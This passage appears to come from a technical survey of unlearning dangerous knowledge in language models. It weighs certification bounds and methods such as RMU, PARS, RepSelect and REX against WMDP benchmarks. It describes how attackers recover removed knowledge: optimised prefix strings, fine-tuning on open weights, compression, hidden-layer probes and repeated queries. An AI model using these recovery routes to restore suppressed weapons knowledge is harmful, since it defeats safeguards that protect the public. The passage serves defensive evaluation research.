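where H is entropy and I is mutual information. For a yes/no label, H(S) is at most log 2, so the right side is never positive and the inequality rules nothing out. Goel and colleagues also estimate how much information about the label the original and unlearned models share, and suggest that a value near zero could serve as a certificate. Their estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is evidence of a leak but a low value certifies nothing.

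A better choice for S is the answer itself. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) define S as the meaning of the response, for example the correct answer to a question. They also explain why checking the model's outputs isn't enough. The last layer of a language model turns its internal vector into one score per vocabulary item, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the output probabilities unchanged. If moving the vector in some direction has only that effect, the encoder can store an answer along that direction without the model ever giving it. The paper's theorem about this gap makes conflicting assumptions. It treats the vector as a fixed function of the text so far but also requires it to contain random noise independent of that text, which the example above doesn't need.

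### A bound for K answers

Suppose a question has K possible answers, all equally likely to be correct. Let Pₛ be the distribution of Z over questions whose correct answer is s, and let P be the overall mixture, the average of the K distributions. A predictor g that guesses the answer from Z has

accuracy = (1/K) Σₛ Pₛ(g = s).

By the definition of total variation, Pₛ(g = s) is at most P(g = s) + TV(Pₛ, P). The predictor always gives exactly one answer, so the probabilities P(g = s) add up to 1. Hence

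accuracy ≤ 1/K + average over s of TV(Pₛ, P).

With K = 4 and an average total variation of 0.05, no predictor can be right more than 30% of the time. For K = 2, the bound equals the best balanced accuracy from the first section, (1 + TV)/2. With more answers, the bound can be loose. For example, if Z reveals only whether the answer is one of the first two or the last two of four, the best accuracy is 50%, but the bound is 75%.

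The same steps work for a restricted test class. Let fₛ(z) be the probability with which a predictor gives the answer s. If each fₛ is c times a function in the class, plus a constant, then

accuracy ≤ 1/K + c · average over s of IPM(Pₛ, P).

This average is the expected IPM that Kong and colleagues used for age, with answers in place of ages.

### The question gives away the answer

A question determines its correct answer, so if Z preserves the question, a predictor with knowledge of the subject can recover the question from Z and use that knowledge to answer it.

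Language models do preserve the question. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under common conditions, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. The model's components are smooth functions of its weights, so the weight settings that give two particular prompts the same vector have zero volume. Random initialisation avoids these settings with probability 1, and ordinary gradient training does not lead into them. Two prompts can still share a vector if someone gives two words identical vectors or rounds the numbers coarsely. The researchers found no such collisions in billions of comparisons on six models.

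They also recover the text in practice, given the vectors for every position at one layer. Their algorithm tries each vocabulary item in the first position, keeps the one that reproduces the first vector, and repeats the search for each later position. For 100 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 items, this takes at most 5 million trials. Recovering the text from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats the difficulty as computational, since only one text fits the vectors. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output probabilities.

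If no two questions share a representation, then TV(Pₛ, P) is 1 − 1/K for every answer, and the bound allows 100% accuracy. This is true of both an expert model and a network with random weights. A bound over all predictors therefore can't distinguish a model with the knowledge from one without it.

To pass, an encoder must merge questions that have different answers. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, with 250 for each of four answers. An encoder could arrange them in 250 sets, each containing one question per answer, and output only the set's number. Nobody could then do better than 25%, and Z would keep about 8 of the 10 bits needed to identify a question. But the encoder needs the answer key to form these sets, so it contains the knowledge that the developer wants to remove. If an encoder without the key merged questions at random, it would need sets of about 100 to hold an expert's accuracy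 down to about 30%, and only about 3 of the 10 bits would survive.

Hiding gender doesn't run into the same problem, even though a photograph usually determines gender too. Everyone knows how to tell a man's face from a woman's, so the secret is only a fact about the person in the photograph, and the encoder can drop that fact while keeping the rest of the face. With dangerous knowledge, the question is public and the secret is the rule that leads from questions to answers.

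### Predictors that bring no knowledge

A certificate for knowledge therefore has to leave out predictors that already have it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to define what remains. They fix a class V of allowed predictors and define the usable information that Z carries about S as

(lowest average log-loss in V without Z) − (lowest average log-loss in V with Z).

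The log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the true value. If V contains every predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information.

Processing data can increase the information usable by a limited class, but it can't increase mutual information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message determines the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it until somebody decrypts it. Similarly, the text of a question already determines the answer, and a trained language model can turn that text into a vector from which a simple probe can extract the answer. Unlearning should undo that conversion, and a developer can test for this without erasing the question.

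*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a suitable comparison by measuring how much a representation adds to a baseline, which here would be the question's own text. Suppose (with invented figures) that a class of small predictors reaches 28% from the text alone and 60% from the text together with Z. The encoder then contributes 32 points. If unlearning lowers the 60% to 29%, it has removed nearly all of that contribution, but only for this class of predictors. Xu and colleagues found on three fairness datasets that features trained to hide an attribute from one class of neural networks often leaked it to another.

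It is not obvious which predictors bring knowledge with them. One approach is to count how many answers they could store. If the correct letters are random and someone fixes 2ᵇ predictors in advance, then with 95% confidence the best of them answers at most a share

1/4 + √( (0.69b + 3) / 2N )

of N questions correctly. For N = 1,300 this is 33% at b = 20 bits and 42% at b = 100, even if Z contains nothing at all about the answers. A neural probe with a million weights can store far more.

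Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, apply a similar count to an attack that puts an optimised string of 100 vocabulary items before each question. The string can hold about 1,500 bits. The test had fewer than 1,300 biology questions, and the attack answered 55% of them. By their estimate this takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could have contained the answers. The attackers optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, which could not have supplied all those answers, but their search also used the original model, which still had the knowledge. To test whether a string can carry answers from one model to another, Feng and colleagues trained a small model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then optimised a string on that model with seven questions. Adding the string before each question raised the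 accuracy of the small model without this training from 39.9% to 53.8%.

Testing a probe on questions it didn't see in training prevents it from succeeding by memorisation alone, but it may still learn patterns in how the questions were written. Feng and colleagues took a model released before anyone had written TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, and trained it on questions about some of the authors. Its accuracy on questions about other authors also rose, although it could not have known anything about them. Such patterns are the main difficulty, and deciding the invented answers by coin flips would rule them out, because nobody could then predict an answer from its question without having seen the flips. This test would show how well an unlearning method removes invented facts, but real knowledge of biology is harder to isolate because a model can infer some of it from harmless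 facts.

### Why the choice of metric matters here

The three metrics differ in how they treat a predictor that already contains the answers. Two encoders of the same 1,000 questions illustrate this. The ignorant encoder places every question at distance 1 from every other. The expert encoder places all questions with the same answer at one point, and the four points lie at distance 1 from one another. The kernel for MMD is narrow, so its value is 1 for two identical representations and about 0 for any two that differ.

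| Average distance between Pₛ and P | Ignorant encoder | Expert encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| MMD | 0.055 | 0.87 |

Total variation and the Wasserstein distance are the same for both encoders, so neither can show whether unlearning turned the expert encoder into the ignorant one. MMD can, because the kernel norm happens to penalise memorisation. A predictor needs a function of norm 1 to read an answer from the expert encoder, but with the ignorant encoder it has to memorise 250 separate points, which takes a function of norm about 16. If a certificate covers functions of norm at most 2, the bound is 25% + 2 × 0.055 = 36% for the ignorant encoder and over 100% for the expert encoder.

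A small MMD still doesn't prove that the answers are gone. An encoder could record them in a pattern so fine that it barely changes the MMD, like the sine wave in the earlier example. Adding noise to Z is the usual remedy for hidden patterns, but here it would take so much noise that an expert could no longer tell the questions apart.

### Retraining the encoder

All these bounds assume a fixed encoder, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives a minimal example. The input X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the answer equals X, and the encoder outputs Z = aX with a = 0. Z is then always 0, so every distance is 0 and the certificate is perfect. If an attacker trains on the loss ½(a − 1)², the gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one step of size 1 gives a = 1 and the encoder then outputs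 the answer every time.

The input in this example already contains the answer, so the attacker only has to restore the connection. In a large model, how fast the knowledge returns depends on what other features survive and how strongly they respond to training. The paper proves that information measured at release can't determine this speed. For example, an attacker can change how fast the model trains without changing any output by multiplying one set of weights by a constant and dividing another by the same constant.

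The simplest fix is to keep the weights private and not let customers fine-tune the model. Otherwise, the certificate would have to cover every encoder that an attacker could reach within a stated amount of training, including any rescaling done beforehand. The paper notes that proving this would require limits on the attacker's progress at every step, but it does not give a proof.

### Answers made of many words

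Gender is one bit, while instructions for making something dangerous can run to hundreds of words. A bound on each word only weakly limits the whole text. Suppose the true answer is one of two, and each word shifts the probability of some yes/no signal by 0.01. If the signals are independent, the total variation is about 0.18 over 500 words and 0.68 over 10,000 words. Without independence, the general bound is the sum of the shifts, which is uninformative after 100 words. An attacker can also spread the request over many conversations.

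The solution is to treat everything the attacker receives as a single representation and bound its distance. Bounding each word separately and adding the bounds would require a limit of 0.0001 per word to keep the total for 500 words within 0.05.

Free-form answers also make estimation harder. The K-answer bound compares groups of questions that share an answer, but when every question has its own answer, each group contains only one question. A developer can replace the open question with a fixed set of options, such as which of four temperatures a procedure requires, but the certificate then covers only those options and not the rest of the procedure. To account for partly correct answers, the developer can score answers from 0 to 1 instead of marking them right or wrong, because total variation limits the average of any such score.

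### Questions nobody tested

Earlier sections showed that a certificate no longer holds when the population changes. An attacker changes it on purpose by choosing which questions to ask and how to phrase them. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) considers a weak attacker who uses only plain questions in various formats, with no optimised strings, and reports that unlearning methods perform poorly even then. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) describes the same failure as poor coverage, where unlearning removes the target for the tested queries but not for untested variants.

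A developer can widen the population by drawing random translations, paraphrases and formats from a published procedure and certifying the average over them. This would cover users whose questions resemble the sample, but not an attacker who searches for the question most likely to reveal the knowledge. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) states the condition needed against such an attacker: for every query and every item of knowledge, the probability that the response reveals the item must stay below a small ε. No sample of questions can establish this, because a single untested query could violate it. A fixed ε also gives less protection when a question is repeated. At ε = 0.01, someone who asks the same question 100 times could have a 63% chance of getting the answer at least once.

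### A leak on one question in a hundred

A small average can hide a complete failure on a few inputs, as with the few people who stand out. Suppose an encoder outputs the same constant for 99% of questions and the correct answer for the remaining 1%. With four answers, the average total variation is 0.0075, so a certificate with a bound of 0.01 is valid. Overall accuracy is 25.75%, barely above guessing. Yet if the population contains 10,000 questions, the encoder reveals 100 answers, and the attacker can tell which ones because their codes differ from the constant.

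An average is often a reasonable measure for loan approvals, since a one-point gap between groups harms few people. It is less suited to dangerous knowledge, because a single answer might give an attacker the step they were missing.

The ratio condition from Pufferfish privacy fixes this. If every output's probabilities under any two answers are within a factor of e^0.1 of each other, then no output can raise the probability of an answer from 25% to more than 27%. But the condition applies to all predictors, including experts, so it again requires erasing the question. A weaker fix is to count leaks under a fixed attack. If no leaks occur in n randomly drawn questions, the leak rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The biology test that Feng and colleagues discuss has fewer than 1,300 questions, so even finding no leaks would only show a rate below roughly 1 in 400. Showing a rate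 below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 questions.

### Matching a model that never saw the material

A developer can ask whether the unlearned model behaves like a reference model trained without the dangerous material, instead of limiting what Z reveals. The reference model also preserves the questions, so an expert's ability to answer them doesn't count against the unlearned model.

An IPM suits this comparison well if it compares question-reply pairs. Suppose the reference model's replies reveal the answer to 26% of the questions, and the total variation distance between the two models' distributions of pairs is at most 0.02. Then the unlearned model reveals at most 28%. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for comparing internal representations as well, because models with similar outputs can still have recoverable internal differences. But the distance between two separately trained networks'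 vectors can be large merely because the networks encode the same content along different axes.

Certified removal, as Guo and colleagues define it, compares the distributions of the models' weights, so unlike a bound on Z, it covers attackers who retrain the model. For example, if the reference model has a 1% chance of regaining the knowledge within 100 training steps, a certified model with ε = 0.1 has at most about a 1.1% chance. However, Guo and colleagues prove their guarantee for convex training problems, and training a language model isn't one. Other researchers have since proved versions for some non-convex problems.

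The reference model may itself contain dangerous knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* notes that safe data can support a harmful task even if training is independent of the excluded examples. The comparison also requires training the reference model, which for a large language model takes about as much compute as training the original.

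### Distributional unlearning

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, define forgetting as a property of the training data. Let p₁ be the unwanted population, p₂ the population to keep and p the edited data. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average under q of the logarithm of q/p. The edited data must satisfy

KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε,

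so that p is far from the first population and close to the second.

For two bell curves of equal width, they calculate the exact trade-off. If α exceeds D = KL(p₁‖p₂), the smallest possible ε is (√α − √D)². With p₁ centred at 0, p₂ at 2 and both of width 1, D is 2. Using p₂ as the edited data gives α = 2 and ε = 0. Raising α to 4.5 moves the centre of the edited data past p₂ to 3 and raises ε to 0.5. In tests on synthetic data, online comments, spam and photographs, starting with the most distinctive unwanted examples reached the target with 15% to 72% fewer deletions than deleting at random.

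For dangerous knowledge, the required distance from p₁ is the weak part of the definition. A large distance only shows that some function can distinguish the two populations, and does not limit what a predictor can learn. Suppose one text in a million in the edited data is dangerous and the rest come from p₂, with no overlap between the two. Then KL(p₁‖p) is 13.8 and KL(p₂‖p) is about 0.000001, which looks like excellent forgetting and preservation. But a training set of a billion texts would still contain a thousand dangerous ones with correct answers, and a good enough learner would learn from them. The theorem in *Distributional Unlearning* is consistent with this, because it guarantees extra loss on the unwanted population of at least α minus the divergence between the two distributions of questions. In this example that divergence is also 13.8, so the guaranteed extra loss is 0.

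*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) replaces the divergence with the error rates of statistical tests and derives bounds on total variation. Its conclusion that the method guarantees a higher loss on the unwanted population doesn't follow from a lower bound on total variation, because the function that separates the populations need not be the model's loss. The upper bound on the distance to the wanted population does limit how far the average of any score between −1 and 1 can be from its average on that population, so the preservation half of the definition is a certificate of the usual kind.

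Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, apply the idea to language-model embeddings. They train a classifier to separate unwanted texts from wanted ones, then use its scores to delete the most distinctive unwanted texts. This method doesn't assume bell-curve distributions. They present it as a way to choose data before retraining or unlearning, and state that it does not edit the model or certify individual deletions. Allouah and colleagues leave a Wasserstein version of their definition to future work.

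### A fixed encoder on the provider's servers

An IPM certificate is best suited to a company that runs an encoder on its own servers and sends customers one vector per text, for example to search a document collection. Customers never receive the weights, so they cannot retrain the encoder. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* states that its results on retraining do not affect bounds for a fixed encoder. The vector also has a fixed length, which avoids the problem of long answers. The company could then certify that customers who train kernel machines of limited norm on these vectors learn little about the answers to a stated set of questions.

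The calculation needs many questions. Suppose the company has 10,000 for each of four answers and another 10,000 drawn from the overall mixture. For all four bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the finite-sample inequality adds a margin of 0.042 to each measured MMD. If each measured MMD is 0.014, about what chance alone would produce, the certificate limits the accuracy of functions of norm 2 to 25% + 2 × 0.056, or about 36%. With 1,300 questions divided in the same way, chance alone would produce an MMD of about 0.09 and the margin would be 0.26, so the limit would be about 95%.

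## What have tests on language models found after dangerous knowledge was removed?

Unlearning can bring a language model's score on questions about weapons close to chance, but in most published tests further training restored much of the lost performance. None of the methods below comes with an IPM certificate for dangerous knowledge. The closest uses MMD as a training penalty rather than as a bound.

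### Pushing harmful text towards noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to make a model that would stay safe even after outsiders obtained its weights and trained it on harmful text. Their own training minimises

stability loss + α · noise loss − β · harmful-text loss.

The stability loss is the usual prediction error on harmless text, and minimizing it protects the model's general abilities. The harmful-text loss has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The noise loss is a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with several kernels that compares the model's representations of harmful text, layer by layer, with random draws from a standard normal distribution.

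The researchers reason that if the representation of each text were pure noise, it would carry no information about the text. But MMD compares samples, so the penalty pools the representations of many texts. Suppose the representation is a single number Z, whose values across all harmful questions follow the standard bell curve. Suppose also that Z is positive when the answer is yes and negative when it is no. The MMD between Z and the noise is then 0, but the sign of Z reveals the answer to every question. Certifying removal would require comparing the representations of texts with different answers, as in the bound for K answers.

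The noise loss still made a large difference. The researchers defended Llama-2-7b-chat, then trained it on harmful questions and answers and had a classifier score its replies from 0 (harmless) to 1. In the strongest of six such tests, the undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.73, while the defended model's rose from 0.05 to 0.12. A version defended without the noise loss reached 0.77. The defence lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, only from 46% to 45%. It also worked on types of harm that the researchers had left out of the defence training, where scores stayed at or below 0.14. The classifier judged whether a reply was harmful, not whether it was correct, so these results are better evidence about the model's behaviour than about its knowledge.

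The paper also has a theorem that a model is hardest to retrain when its internal activations carry the least information about the input. The proof uses a simplified description of training, and the conclusion doesn't hold in general. In the earlier example with Z = aX and a = 0, the representation carries no information, but one training step restores the answer.

Rosati and colleagues say that stronger training can still defeat Representation Noising and that the method is sensitive to its settings. It also failed against harmful questions from a different collection. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues later tested Representation Noising along with other safeguards. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites their evaluation as evidence that further training routinely undoes safeguards on models with public weights.

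### Wasserstein distances on weights and losses

*OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for unlearning everything about a chosen entity, such as a public figure. The method penalizes the Wasserstein distance between the model's new and original weights, rather than between representations, and approximates that distance by projecting the weights onto random directions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 20 subjects of popular Wikipedia pages, the penalty raised a combined score for forgetting from 82.6 to 87.8 and left the score for retained knowledge at 46.6.

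A small value of this distance means that the new weights resemble those of a model that had the knowledge, so it isn't evidence of removal. The distance also ignores where each weight sits in the network, so rearranging the same weights leaves it at 0 but can change the model's behaviour completely.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, apply the 2-Wasserstein distance to losses. Their method first raises the model's loss on the examples to forget, then repairs its performance on similar examples that it should keep. The repair can bring back some of the forgotten examples without changing the average loss. For example, four losses of 3 could become 0, 0, 6 and 6, which still average 3 although the model now gets two of the examples right. The penalty sorts the losses before and after the repair and compares them in order:

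W₂ = √( average of (new loss − old loss)² ).

It is 3 in this example, so training would resist the change. But each loss describes only the model's own answers, so the distance doesn't limit what another predictor could extract from the model's representations.

### WMDP and RMU

Most tests of unlearning for dangerous knowledge use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

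The same paper introduced RMU. If h(t) is the model's internal vector for a piece of text t at a chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the original model's vector, RMU minimises

average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over dangerous text + α · average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over other text.

Here u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far to push. In tests by Jin and colleagues, RMU lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%, while its MMLU accuracy stayed at 82.4%.

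A multiple-choice score shows only which of four options the model favours, not what its internal vectors contain.

### What the hidden layers still contain

The theorem by Reisizadeh and colleagues puts figures on the gap between a model's output and its internal vectors. Let v be a direction in the space of Z, the vector that enters the last layer, and let S be the answer. Along v, the position of Z is μ_S, which depends on the answer, plus bell-shaped noise with standard deviation τ. Moving Z by one unit along v changes the scores of the possible next words by at most ε, apart from a constant added to all of them. Then, measured in nats,

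information about S in Z ≥ ½ ln(1 + N/τ²),

information about S in the next word, given the text so far ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S).

N is the entropy power of μ_S, which equals the variance of μ_S if μ_S is Gaussian. If that variance is 9, τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the representation Z contains at least 1.15 nats of information about S, and the next word carries at most 0.0009 nats. If ε is 0, the next word carries no information about S, regardless of how much Z contains.

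The theorem is of little use for questions with a fixed correct answer. If S can take only four values, so can μ_S. Its entropy power is then 0, and the first bound guarantees nothing. The second bound conditions on the text so far, which includes the question, and the question already determines the correct answer. The information in the second bound is therefore 0 for every model, including one that prints the answer.

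The experiments are better evidence. For each layer of an unlearned model, the researchers trained a probe that generates text from that layer's vectors. It started as a copy of the model's own last layer and learned from 80% of the questions that the model was supposed to forget. They then tested it on the remaining 20%. They used three benchmarks:

- From TOFU, they took a set of 400 questions about 20 fictitious authors. The researchers used a model with one billion parameters and checked whether each generated answer implied the correct one.
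- MUSE-News has 100 news articles to continue word for word and 100 questions about news. The model was LLaMA2-7B.
- For the biology part of WMDP, they turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones for the model Zephyr-7B, and another language model graded the answers.

On all three benchmarks, the probes recovered information that the models' own answers did not show. For one MUSE question whose correct answer was 2005, models unlearned by three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a probe three layers before the last produced 2005 for each. On WMDP, three methods scored near zero at the output, but the probes still recovered substantial content from the hidden layers. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared, 31.2% against 41.6% and 42.5% for two others, but the probes recovered much more from its hidden layers.

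The test sets were small. A fifth of the MUSE data is 20 articles and 20 questions, so an average score on it can easily be off by ten points. A probe can also learn how such questions are usually answered, as in Feng and colleagues' test with TOFU. Running the same probes on a model that had never seen the material would show how much of the probes' success comes from leftover knowledge.

### Training against the probes

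Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression). It trains probes on four layers to reproduce the text to forget, then changes the model to make those probes fail. If φ* stands for the best probes for the current model, the training minimises

forget loss + α · retain loss − β · (average loss of φ*).

The forget loss comes from NPO (negative preference optimization), an older method that makes unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model. The table compares PARS with plain NPO and with SAM, which combines NPO with a search for weights where small changes have little effect. Each cell shows the scores before and after a relearning test, and lower scores are better.

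| Method | TOFU answers | MUSE answers | MUSE word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 63.7 | 56.3 |
| NPO | 18.6, 20.4 | 41.3, 50.1 | 0.3, 41.5 |
| SAM | not tested | 42.3, 50.1 | 0.0, 41.3 |
| PARS | 13.0, 20.4 | 40.1, 45.3 | 0.9, 26.8 |

PARS held up best on MUSE, but on TOFU it ended level with NPO. The paper's summary overstates these results. It reports that after relearning, PARS scores 61% lower than SAM on word-for-word text and 19% lower on answers, but the paper's tables give 35% and 10%. The summary also claims perfect forgetting on TOFU, where the score is 13.0, and an 82.7% reduction in leaks when someone samples 64 answers to a question. In the tables, that leak score falls by 13%, from 84.3 to 73.7.

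The paper's claim that PARS gives "stronger guarantees of erasure" is based on measurements rather than a proof. A trained probe gives only a lower bound on what the best predictor could recover. The paper reports no WMDP results for PARS. On MUSE, the PARS model still scored 40.1 on answers before any relearning, nearly two thirds of the original model's score.

The relearning test is hard to interpret because it trains models on part of the material later used to evaluate them. After this training, one unlearned model scored 78.9 on word-for-word text, above the original model's 56.3. That model must therefore have learned some of the text during the test, and the same may be true of the others.

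### Editing what is specific to a fact

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem in 2024 by training on one set of facts and testing on another from the same subject. If accuracy on the second set rises, the training can't have supplied those answers directly, so most of the rise must come from knowledge still in the model. They found that this training recovered facts from models that had supposedly unlearned them.

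In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) offer an explanation for why supposedly forgotten facts can return when a model is trained on other facts about the same subject. When they made a small model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the change also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. Most of the edit had affected what the two sentences have in common, and training on related facts can repair those shared parts.

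Each change to a block of the network is a product of the activations that enter it and the gradients that come back from its output. Before computing this product, CIR removes the directions in which each of the two varies most across the training texts, so what remains is more specific to the fact.

The researchers tested CIR with Llama-3.1-8B on 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They stopped unlearning once the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit, no older method lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they raised the limit to 3% for the older methods. Even with the looser limit for those methods, after a relearning test on separate facts, CIR had reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best older method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. Some of the accuracy that returned may have come from guessing, since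 the correct option was the longest one in 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which accuracy rose.

The follow-up method, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), shrinks the common directions instead of removing them. It finds the 512 strongest directions in the combined edit and multiplies the part along direction i by

λ_min / λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the strength of that direction and λ_min is the smallest of the 512 strengths. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest therefore keeps a tenth of its size.

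The researchers also measured where the weight changes fell in Llama-3.1-8B. Within the directions they analysed, the top 50 accounted for 33% to 41% of the change from older unlearning methods, 34% of the change from relearning, and about 6% of the change from RepSelect. Relearning therefore had less of RepSelect's edit to undo.

Researchers tested RepSelect on three models and five datasets, and stopped every method at the same limit on damage to ordinary text. After relearning on separate examples, the reduction in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five older methods. On WMDP biology with Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of each word in the reference answer was 0.017 after unlearning and 0.033 after relearning. The researchers also designed an attack that uses knowledge of how RepSelect works, and ran it on two models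 and two datasets. It recovered less than ordinary relearning, reaching 0.023.

RepSelect was less effective against harmful tendencies. On a dataset of replies that support animal abuse, the probability of each word after relearning was only about 13% lower than without unlearning. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds with each word, leaving a 50-word answer with about 0.1% of its original probability. But that figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can give the same advice in many others.

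Both methods handle small collections of facts. Sondej and Yang say that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and that good training data for this hardly exists.

### Surviving compression

Knowledge can also return without any training. Many operators compress a model before using it, for example by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels so that the weight fits in 4 bits. If unlearning changes each weight only slightly, most weights round to the same level as they would have before unlearning, and the change disappears.

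MANSU, a method from Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, makes fewer but larger changes:

1. It estimates which parts of the network cause the model to give the unwanted answers and selects ten layers.
2. It changes weights in those layers but skips the ones that matter most for text the model should still handle well.
3. It enlarges every change that is smaller than the gap between two rounding levels.

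The paper says that the third step guarantees that its changes to the weights survive compression, but this holds only for some weights. The rounding levels are closer together near zero, and the method uses the smallest gap between levels as the minimum change. A weight farther from zero can change by that amount and still round to its old level. The software also estimates the gap only to within a factor of ten. Even a guarantee that every rounded weight changes would not guarantee that the knowledge is gone.

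On WMDP biology, MANSU lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 76.3% to 43.0%, and compression lowered it further to 39.0%. MMLU accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.3%. Plain NPO did almost as well, with biology accuracy of 44.3% before compression and 42.3% after, and MMLU accuracy of 56.3%. The simplest older method, which trains the model to predict the dangerous text badly, left biology accuracy at 26.0%, rising to 31.0% after compression, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy to 23.5%, about what guessing would give. On Qwen-3-8B, MANSU lowered biology accuracy only from 80.3% to 61.7%, or 58.1% after compression.

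These comparisons cover only compression, and unlearning that survives compression may not survive relearning. An outsider who trains the model can change the same weights by as much as the unlearning did.

### Removable experts

Jin and colleagues try to move the knowledge into parts of the model that the developer can delete. They work with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each word to a few of them. Their method, REX, has four steps:

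1. It adds eight experts to every layer, copied from those that dangerous text uses more than ordinary text does.
2. During further training, dangerous text changes only the new experts, while ordinary text changes only the old ones and has to manage without the new ones. The router learns to send dangerous text to the new experts.
3. The developer deletes the new experts.
4. A light round of RMU suppresses the knowledge that remains.

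The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology for three models. The last two columns show accuracy after further training on ordinary instruction data, from which the researchers had removed life-science content.

| Model | Original | New experts deleted | RMU applied as well | After further training | RMU alone, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 78.3% |
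| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 60.8% |

For the first two models, further training returned accuracy almost exactly to its level before RMU, so only the effect of deleting the experts lasted. In Gemma, about 40% of RMU's effect survived. The training used no biology data, so a customer could restore much of the knowledge by accident.

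The paper's headline result is better, with accuracy on Qwen3.5 rising only from 32.4% to 42.8% after further training and the other two models ending at 55.0% and 41.3%. In that test, the developer puts the new experts back, trains the complete model and then deletes them again, so the new experts absorb much of what the training restores. This is useful for a developer who wants to finish training a model before releasing it. An outsider doesn't have the deleted experts, so the figures in the table describe that case better.

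REX worked better in cybersecurity. Qwen3.5 started at 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions, and the released version scored 28.2%. Further training without the deleted experts raised the score to 35.9%.

The removal also lowered accuracy on related subjects. Biology unlearning reduced Qwen3.5's MMLU accuracy from 82.4% to 77.2%. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decrease across the three models.

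### Leaving the material out of pretraining

Developers can leave dangerous texts out of a new model's training data, so that there is less to remove afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, filtering out text related to biological threats. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

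Filtering has to be accurate, because the whole model can learn from any dangerous text it misses. Jin and colleagues describe several methods that keep such text in the data but let it change only a designated set of weights, which the developer can later delete. Like filtering, these methods require training from scratch, so they can't be used on a model that already exists. Jin and colleagues also tried using only this restriction on weight changes to move knowledge within an already trained Intern-S2. After they deleted the new experts, accuracy on WMDP biology was still 68.4%, compared with 64.3% for their full method before RMU.
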